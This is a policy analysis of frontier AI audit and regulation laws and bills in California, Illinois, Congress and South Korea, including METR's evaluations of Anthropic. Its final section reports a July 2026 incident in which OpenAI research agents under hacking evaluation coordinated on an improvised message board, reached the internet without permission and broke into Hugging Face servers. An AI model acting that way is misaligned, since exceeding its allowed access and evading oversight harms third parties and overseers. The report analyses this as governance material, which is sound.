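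SB 813 expressly does not require developers to use an IVO or have a covered audit, and it gives them little legal reason to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An early draft would have made certification a defence to some claims. A later draft would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. Legislators dropped both provisions. The presumption would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but it would also have made it harder for victims to win compensation if a model had been certified by mistake.

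### What counts as a covered audit

Both California laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. The definition has no compute or revenue threshold, so it can include work for a small company. It leaves out much of what AI safety evaluators do. The examples below apply the wording to four kinds of work:

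| Work | Covered audit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework | Yes | State law requires large frontier developers to follow their frameworks |
| Checking a company's controls for a hiring tool under California's rules on automated decisions | Probably | The company may need those controls to comply with state law |
| Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon | Probably not | The work tests the model, not the company's controls |
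| Checking only whether a developer complies with Illinois's SB 315 | Probably not | "State law" appears to mean California law |

An earlier version of SB 813 would have covered audits of whether the model itself met minimum safety or security requirements in state law. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a draft with two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. Neither set is in the enacted text. As a result, the state will designate IVOs for their skill at assessing risk, but the audits it regulates cover internal controls.

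In another respect, the definition became broader, because the enacted version includes voluntary audits. A 2025 draft of AB 1405 covered only audits that a state statute required, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. That draft would not have applied to an outside check of an SB 53 framework, because SB 53 does not require one.

### Virginia's study and the White House deadline

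Supporters of these laws also mention a third state, Virginia. Its HB 797 directed a state commission on technology and science to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend legislation, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which campaigns for outside audits and testified for California's bills, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. Virginia has so far placed no duty on developers or auditors.

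A federal deadline comes sooner. On December 3, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House's AI task force that by December 31 they would hire outside auditors, form internal safety-monitoring teams and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

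The deadlines come from a September White House accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news outlet Semafor, calls "nonbinding". Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, even if the auditor started work months later.

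The accord may still have some effect, because the promise is public and it will be fairly easy to see which companies have named an auditor. Anthropic had already begun to give outsiders more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes the accord as a pledge to work with outside "auditors or evaluators" and announces that staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, will have access similar to an employee's.

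### Kept promises and safe models

An auditor might certify that a company kept the promises in its safety framework, or that its model is safe. Auditors can usually check the promises against records of what the company did, but certifying safety requires predicting how the model will behave in situations nobody has tested. A company could follow a weak framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model, or break its framework without endangering anyone.

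Evaluators can sometimes assess risk with more confidence than they can assess compliance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An auditor checking compliance would need a firmer answer about the threshold, which METR could not give even with extensive access to private data.

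The review was part of a larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent just over eleven weeks at the company from August to October, or about 28 person-weeks on a single subject. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

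Readers cannot check most of the evidence for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is legitimate. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on anything Anthropic had removed. The evaluators also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

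In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for publishing such evidence because nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgements that outsiders can't inspect. Under Illinois's SB 315, the regulator and the public both get redacted copies of the audit report. Illinois could still have protected commercial secrets by sending the full report to the regulator and redacting only the public copy.

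The terms of an evaluation also affect how much readers can trust it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an October review of a different part of the risk report, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if Anthropic had vetoed the review, the public might never have learned that it existed. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

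METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few participants and insufficiently specific questions. Anthropic gave METR greater access later that year. This is only one case, and another developer might respond to criticism by choosing a less critical evaluator.

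### Standards, fees and different state laws

Business groups object that the states are regulating a profession that barely exists. At a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because no objective standards existed for judging auditors' quality, according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public hearings. The Chamber warned that a register without such standards would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust. Latham & Watkins, whose clients may have to find auditors, also expects few qualified candidates at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or the independence that Illinois requires.

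Some researchers who want more outside scrutiny share part of this concern. Cotra writes that researchers have not agreed on how to tell whether a more capable AI system would work against human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intended and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

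Supporters can reply that the two states mainly require compliance checks, which need less new science. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, restricted access to its weights or reported an incident on time, even if nobody knows how to prove a model safe. Legislators may also have to create demand for audits before many people will train as auditors. These are good reasons to start with compliance, but companies and officials should not describe a successful compliance audit as proof of safety.

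Illinois's audit duty, however, starts on the day California's criteria for IVOs are due, and a year before California's register must open. The first auditors under SB 315 will therefore have little guidance from California on how to do the work.

Payment can also compromise an auditor's independence. Illinois and California both forbid developers from making an auditor's fee depend on the result, but a developer can still hire someone else the next year, so an auditor that wants to keep a valuable client has a reason to be lenient. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, which removes the most obvious conflict. But it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis, and it still depended on Anthropic for permission to see the evidence.

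Illinois could reduce this dependence by assigning auditors to companies and paying them out of fees. The state will already be charging large developers for the cost of administering SB 315. But state officials would have to know enough to choose good auditors, and the auditors would still come from the same small group of qualified people.

Companies also complain that each state is writing its own rules. Levi and colleagues describe Illinois's act as part of an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the three state laws share a core template, and that Illinois bars its cities and counties from adding their own AI rules. A developer can also satisfy Illinois law by following a federal law or guidance the state has designated as substantially equivalent. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept existing reports and audits,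 where practicable, if they meet its requirements.

The objection has more force for auditors than for the developers' basic duties. A firm checking one developer's framework might need to meet Illinois's competence test, register in California and, if Virginia adds a licence, apply for that too. This is manageable for a large accounting firm but harder for a nonprofit with a few dozen researchers, so different state rules could reduce the number of auditors with the most relevant skills.

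### Financial auditors and notified bodies

Supporters often compare AI auditors with the firms that check companies' accounts. The Transparency Coalition argues that these firms stake their reputation on each audit, citing Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But fear for its reputation did not make Andersen stop Enron's fraud in time. Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, so Andersen risked losing a great deal of income if it audited strictly.

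Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to register and inspect the auditors of listed companies. It also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients, and required the lead partner on each audit to step aside after five years. California's new register has no routine inspections and no rotation rule. Financial auditors also have detailed accounting standards that define terms such as revenue and debt, while an AI auditor often has only the developer's own definition of an unacceptable risk. Even with these standards, a financial audit is an opinion about whether the accounts are fair, and does not promise that the company is a sound investment.

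The EU's notified bodies have more power, because a manufacturer can't lawfully sell a product that needs their certificate until it has one. They are organisations, often private companies, that a national authority has approved to examine certain products before sale. Under the EU AI Act, most providers of systems with a listed purpose, such as hiring tools, will assess their own compliance. Notified bodies will mainly examine systems in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, and some systems that identify people by their bodies or faces. They do not check general-purpose models.

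| | Financial audit of a US listed company | EU notified body | Illinois audit | California covered audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs one? | Companies with publicly traded shares | Makers of certain products | Large frontier developers | Nobody, under the 2026 laws |
| Who approves the examiner? | A national oversight board registers it | A national authority designates it | The developer selects it under the act's criteria | The state registers it |
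| What is the standard? | Accounting rules | Legal and technical requirements for the product | The act and the developer's framework | Controls needed to comply with state law |
| Who usually pays? | The company | The manufacturer | The developer | The client |

Notified bodies have also made serious mistakes. In 2010 French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse was filling breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified its quality system. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the devices, but it had to act on evidence that something was wrong. EU rules for medical devices now require surprise visits.

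An AI auditor that checks only internal controls could make a similar mistake. A developer's records might show that it ran every promised test, even though the deployed model behaved differently from the one tested. To detect this, the auditor would need to test the model customers use. Illinois's access rule might allow such a test if the auditor could show that it was reasonably necessary, but the auditor's opinion under SB 315 is on compliance.

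### Deciding who must be audited

A law that requires audits must also specify which companies need them. Illinois uses training compute and revenue, so its audit requirement leaves out the same companies as California's heavier duties, including well-funded labs with no revenue. The White House accord's deadlines apply only to developers that signed it.

California requires auditors to join its register before offering a covered audit, but the register does not require developers to have one. If California later required audits, its legislature would have to choose a trigger, such as compute, revenue or market entry, to decide which developers needed them.

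Auditors could help apply a compute threshold by checking a developer's records of its training runs. But under SB 315, a company hires an auditor only after concluding that it is a large frontier developer. A company that wrongly counts its largest run as slightly below 10²⁶ operations will therefore have no auditor to correct the figure.

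## Several attachment points in one law: US federal bills and South Korea's AI Basic Act

Illinois requires an audit only if a company meets both a training-compute condition and a revenue condition. Bills in the US Congress combine more than two triggers, as does South Korea's AI Basic Act, which is already law. Whether a law joins its triggers with "and" or "or" can change its coverage as much as the numerical thresholds do.

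### "And" and "or"

Suppose a country has 40 AI developers. Twelve have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, nine spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and six do both. A law that requires both facts covers six companies. A law that accepts either one covers

12 + 9 − 6 = 15

because the six appear in both lists. The two versions disagree about nine companies: six that trained a large model on a modest budget, and three that spend heavily on smaller models.

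Adding a second condition to a law with "and" can only narrow its coverage, while adding one with "or" can only widen it. A company can escape an "and" law by staying below either threshold, but it has to stay below both to escape an "or" law. The drawback of "or" is that one badly chosen threshold is enough to cover companies that legislators never meant to include.

An early US proposal, published by Sen. Blumenthal's office in 2023, would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed either sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. A small firm with one face-recognition product would have had to register, however little computing it used.

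### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. Obernolte's office calls it a national, risk-based framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

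The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) stacks three tiers, and a company in a higher tier also has all the duties of the tiers below:

| Tier | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
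| Large frontier developer | The above, plus revenue over $50 million *and* at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | The above, plus revenue over $5 billion *and* at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) for continuing assessment |

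The financial thresholds cover the previous 36 months, so the top tier starts at an average of about $139 million a month in revenue and $278 million a month in spending. Officials would apply the test on the first day of every month. A fast-growing company would move up within weeks of passing the thresholds, whereas under California's SB 53 it might not move up until the following January.

Spending includes the cost of training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company records it in its accounts. A retailer with huge sales and one large model, which SB 53 treats as a large developer, would stay in the bottom tier if it spent only $300 million a year on AI, or $900 million over three years.

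Requiring both conditions is harder to justify for a lab that spends $1.5 billion a year and sells nothing, which would also stay in the bottom tier. The spending condition already excludes small firms, so the $50 million revenue condition mainly exempts well-funded labs that have not started selling. Dropping the revenue condition would cover these labs and still exclude the retailer.

Even in the bottom tier, such a lab could be fined under the FRONTIER Act, whereas SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. Any frontier developer that broke the act's reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so an incident report 30 days late could cost up to $30 million. Reportable incidents include "loss of control" of a model, even if no one is hurt. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified, though the bill does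 not define loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials had still not settled which incidents count.

The definition of an affiliate also seems to contain a mistake. Companies must add their affiliates' revenue and spending to their own, but the bill defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". On a literal reading, a directly owned subsidiary would not count, so a developer near a threshold could stay below it by moving part of its research into one.

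### What the licensed organizations would judge

The two upper tiers involve different checks. A large developer's yearly auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, as in Illinois. The IVO that a very large developer hires checks whether the framework and the company's other precautions are adequate for both internal use and release. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that about five companies are very large developers.

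Good enough has a definition: the precautions must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce benefits worth $100 billion and sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe costing $50 trillion. The expected loss is

0.001 × $50 trillion = $50 billion

and the model passes. If the chance is really one in 400, the expected loss is $125 billion and the model fails. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented accident that finely, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The definition also lets a very useful model carry more risk than a less useful one, even if the benefits go to its customers and the risk falls on everyone.

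An IVO would report at least every six months, to the regulator and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response to any recommended corrections. The IVO would then have seven days to say whether the response was adequate. The regulator could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

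This duty begins one year after the regulator first licenses an IVO with room for a client, or 90 days after a company enters the top tier, whichever is later. The assessments would therefore never start if no suitable organization applied for a licence. If the regulator took the full 180 days the bill allows for writing the licensing rules and then issued a licence immediately, the assessments would start about eighteen months after enactment.

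The regulator would be new. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill creates the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in a single line of the definitions, although the holder would have to write several sets of rules within those 180 days. The bill lets the Under Secretary charge large developers for the cost of registration, but specifies no amount of funding for the rest of the work.

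### Thresholds that only go up

The Under Secretary could raise any of the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Reviews would take place at least every two years, and changes would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

A threshold that the Under Secretary can raise but not lower appeals to companies, because only Congress could extend the act to small developers. It also spares the regulator from overseeing a growing number of unimportant models as computing becomes cheaper. But the bill tells the Under Secretary to choose the levels that best separate dangerous developers from harmless ones, taking account of better algorithms, which are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If the first review found that the threshold was missing dangerous models, the Under Secretary would have no power to lower it.

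### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It would apply to every frontier developer, including a lab with no customers. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would need written findings, would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings.

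Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model that the developer trained largely on its outputs. This would stop a company from getting round an order by distilling the model into a smaller one, which most laws that rely on training compute fail to prevent.

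### From the June draft to the November revision

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much broader discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft had two tiers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a company counted as a frontier developer only if it had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $50 million in revenue. The heavier duties started at $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

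The draft therefore did not cover a lab without revenue, however large its models. The July bill moved the $50 million condition up a tier, so compute alone brings a company under the bill. It also added the spending conditions and required licensed IVOs only for the top tier. The June draft would have required them for every large developer, with a check every six months and penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

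Not every change made the bill stricter or better funded. The June draft protected employees who reported violations, but the July bill has no such section. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) notes that the draft also authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that was to run the scheme.

Both versions would have overridden some state laws. The June draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The July bill's clause had no time limit but covered only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the clause was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois.

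Combined with the new tiers, this clause would have removed duties from some companies. For example, a developer might have $600 million in yearly revenue, spend $200 million a year on AI and have trained one frontier model. SB 53 requires that developer to publish and follow a safety framework. Under the July bill, its three-year spending of $600 million would put it in the bottom tier, which has no framework duty. California could no longer impose one either.

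Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called the July bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft but said important issues remained (quoted in Capitol Releases). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and other groups asked the Senate instead for binding safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

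Trahan announced a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, in a press release that Targeted News Service carried. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, so the developer in the example would keep its duties in California. The revision still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the earlier version, had not formally joined the revision in early December, though Trahan was still talking to him.

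### Approval before release and evaluators inside the company

Two rival proposals give the government a larger role. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. In September, Schiff had argued for mandatory independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). The MONITOR Act, like the FRONTIER Act, relies on IVOs to do the checking.

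OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls. Licensing requires the developer to produce evidence before the public bears the risk. The company cannot release a model until the checks are finished, whereas under a reporting law it can. This delay is also the main drawback, because a slow regulator would hold back harmless models along with dangerous ones. And a duty that begins with release does not by itself restrain a company that keeps its strongest model for its own research.

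The SAFE AI Act would begin earlier. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline in November and then a discussion draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Jacobs's office, adds that the bill would impose civil penalties and let states pass stronger rules.

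Under a further provision, CAISI could require a company to specify and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities or development inputs grow. It could also require a stated level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on inputs would be easier to check than a limit on capabilities. If a company were allowed to no more than double its research computing in a year, for example, an inspector could compare its chip-hours from one year to the next. Such a limit would count the experiments that a compute threshold for finished models leaves out. But it would not restrain gains from better algorithms, and Kaplan attributes most recent progress to algorithms. A limit on capabilities would cover those gains, but the company would learn it had exceeded the limit only after building the model.

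The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability applies once harm occurs, so no one has to predict which models will be dangerous. If the final text made liability strict enough, Hugging Face could have sought compensation for the July break-in without showing that OpenAI had broken a safety rule. Compensation helps less when a disaster costs more than the company is worth.

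Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but criticise its timing. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after enactment.

None of these proposals is law. The figures for the FRONTIER Act in this table come from the July text:

| Proposal | Trigger | Duty-holder | Moment | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
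| Great American AI Act (June draft) | A model above 10²⁶ operations *and* revenue over $50 million; heavier duties above $500 million | Developer | A report at release; an IVO check every six months | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act | A model above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties depend on revenue *and* spending | Developer | A report at release; an IVO assessment at least every six months; emergency orders at any time | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
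| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Developer | Approval before release | The developer may not release the model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model | Developer | Government tests before deployment | Blocked release, civil penalties and liability to third parties |

### Federal review without a statute

The federal government already reviews some models before public release, under a voluntary framework that the White House set up by executive order in June 2026. Certain frontier developers share their models with the government, and officials assess the dangers to national security and cybersecurity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

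In practice, voluntary review has worked almost like an approval requirement. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes OpenAI's announcement that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to release GPT-5.6 broadly. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise this approach.

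The existing review begins only when a developer chooses to take part. A company that declined would break no law, though it might damage its relations with an important customer and regulator. The voluntary arrangement also gives companies less protection than a statute would. The July FRONTIER Act would have made its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could have challenged in court any restriction imposed on those grounds without such an order.

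A compulsory review can be weak too. The Institute for Security and Technology examined an OpenAI proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that such a review would constrain developers only to the extent that the agency had the staff and tools to keep up. For example, if CAISI had two teams and received five new models at once, each needing a month of one team's work, it would need two and a half months to evaluate them all. With a 60-day deadline, one model could be released before its evaluation was finished.

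### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. It covers companies that develop AI or build it into products and services, including foreign companies whose activities affect the Korean market or Korean users. A presidential decree sets most of the figures.

The act has several triggers, each of which creates duties on its own. One is training compute. The developer of a system above the compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but the system must also use the most advanced technology and pose risks that could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

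A model must meet all three conditions, so the trigger is very narrow. When the act took effect, the ministry said it knew of no model in Korea or abroad that did. The second and third conditions also require judgement, so a developer above 10²⁶ operations can still argue that it has no duties. The EU's presumption leaves developers less room to argue, because they have to rebut it.

Another trigger is use. The act lists areas in which AI is "high-impact", including energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loan decisions and the assessment of schoolchildren. A company that offers a high-impact system must manage its risks, be able to explain the system's results as far as technically possible, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep documents. The company must decide for itself whether its system is high-impact, but can ask the ministry to confirm.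 A Korean start-up with a loan-scoring tool can have these duties even if its model took far less computing than the other trigger requires.

Companies must also tell users in advance when a product relies on high-impact or generative AI, and label generated content. This duty has no size threshold.

The act also requires foreign companies without an office in Korea to appoint a domestic representative if they meet any one of three thresholds set by the decree. The thresholds are total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year, revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (roughly $7 million), and an average of at least a million Korean users a day over three months. An American company with total revenue of 300 billion won, AI revenue of 12 billion won and 50,000 Korean users a day would need a representative because its AI revenue is above the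 second threshold.

The representative submits the safety results to the ministry and helps the company meet its duties for high-impact systems. This gives officials someone to contact in Korea, which matters because the largest models come from abroad. The EU's similar rule has no size test, so it leaves fewer gaps but burdens more small companies.

The maximum administrative fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. It applies to a company that fails to tell users about AI, fails to appoint a representative or disobeys a ministry order to stop or correct a violation. A developer that neglects its safety duties therefore faces a fine only if it also disobeys such an order. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which ends in late January 2027, and to investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights.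 The first year therefore offers little evidence about how well the law's combination of attachment points works.

### A cheap test before an expensive one

Triggers can also work in sequence, so that a simple test decides who has to undergo a more demanding one. In the EU, the presumption at 10²⁵ operations starts a closer look at the model. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act require a frontier model and then a finding of imminent risk.

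Suppose developers release 200 models in a year and a thorough safety evaluation costs $2 million per model. Evaluating every model would cost $400 million. A compute threshold that limited evaluations to the 20 largest models would reduce the total to $40 million.

The saving has a drawback, because a two-stage test catches a dangerous model only if the model is above the threshold and the evaluation recognises the danger. Suppose ten of the 200 models are dangerous, eight of those ten are above the threshold, and the evaluation recognises six of the eight. Four dangerous models get through. Better evaluations could catch two of them, but not the two below the threshold, which nobody examined.

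Legislators can cover some of these cases by adding an alternative criterion at the first stage. The EU does this by letting the Commission designate models below its threshold. The July FRONTIER Act has no equivalent. If officials learned that a new model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations could help someone build a biological weapon, the Secretary of Commerce could use an emergency order only if the model derived from one already under an order. Otherwise, Congress would have to change the threshold first.

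## Six activities tested against each attachment point

The FRONTIER Act's threshold can miss a dangerous model trained just below it. The other attachment points also miss some cases, and testing each one against the same six activities makes them easier to compare.

The table covers laws that are in force or have a start date, so it leaves out the bills in Congress. "Caught" means the attachment point creates a duty, even a light one, for whoever carries out the activity. "Partly" means it does so only in some cases, or lawyers disagree about whether it does. The lab in the first row is as large as OpenAI, and its model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The column for chips, data centres and cloud services is an exception to the rule about which laws count. Little besides export controls is in force there, so the column also includes the reports on computing clusters that the United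 States required until January 2025 and the customer checks it proposed in 2024, as if both applied.

| Activity | Training compute | Chips, data centres and cloud | Company size | Market entry | Use | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A lab runs an unreleased model only inside the company | Caught: California's rules start with the training run | Partly: officials would know about the cluster but not the model | Caught: large developers must report on internal risks | Partly: lawyers dispute whether internal use counts | Missed: no decision about a person | Partly: from 2028, if the lab works in Illinois |
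| 2. A foreign developer publishes open weights free of charge | Partly: only above 10²⁵ in the EU | Partly: its chips may need a licence, but its weights do not | Missed: no model above 10²⁶ | Caught: publishing weights counts as supply in the EU | Missed: a general model has no listed use | Missed: below Illinois's thresholds |
| 3. A small firm fine-tunes an open-weight model on rented computers and sells it | Missed: too little extra training | Partly: the cloud provider would check who the firm is | Missed: too small | Partly: few EU duties unless the product is high-risk | Partly: only if sold or used for a listed decision | Missed: too small |
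| 4. A company builds an agent on another firm's model | Missed: no new training | Missed: it buys access to a model, not computers | Missed: it has trained no frontier model | Partly: few EU duties unless the agent is high-risk | Partly: only if the agent helps make a listed decision | Missed: it has trained no frontier model |
| 5. A model trained below 10²⁵ matches last year's best | Missed: below the EU and US lines | Missed: a modest cluster is enough | Partly: only if the company has also trained a larger model | Caught: basic EU duties, more if the Commission designates it | Missed: a general model has no listed use | Missed: the audit concerns larger models |
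| 6. A lab with no revenue or product trains past 10²⁶ | Caught: California's rules start with the training run | Partly: only if its cluster is large enough | Missed: revenue below $500 million | Missed: it supplies nothing | Missed: no decision about a person | Missed: revenue below $500 million |

Only five of the 36 entries are clear catches. Activities 3 and 4, which are probably the most common in business, have none.

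### The July 2026 break-in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's chronology of the first activity. In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. In late May an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 did not understand how significant this was, and OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations.

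Starting on July 10, agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. The model that did most of the damage was for internal use only, so the harm came before any market release.

California's SB 53 was the only American frontier AI law in effect at the time. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act the most explicit attempts, among the laws it examined, to address internal use. Under SB 53, a large developer's safety framework must explain how the company assesses the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The company must also review its assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house. These duties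 applied before any harm occurred and addressed much the same danger.

But the company writes that framework itself. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The law may not have required the framework to cover the main model. OpenAI describes that model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models, but that does not establish that it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

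SB 53 probably did not require an incident report, since nobody was hurt. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments had limited some categories to incidents that actually caused harm. KQED contrasts this with California's rule that hacked companies must disclose data breaches. The victim of an attack like this one could therefore have to disclose it even though the company whose models carried it out did not.

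A broader definition would have helped only if the deadline ran from the first warning signs. SB 53 allows 15 days, so a deadline counted from July 20 would have fallen on August 4, two weeks after OpenAI made the incident public. OpenAI dates the first unauthorised internet access to May 26. A deadline counted from that day would have fallen on June 10, a month before the break-in. OpenAI could have argued that nobody had yet recognised an incident, so a law of this kind would have to define which early signs start the deadline.

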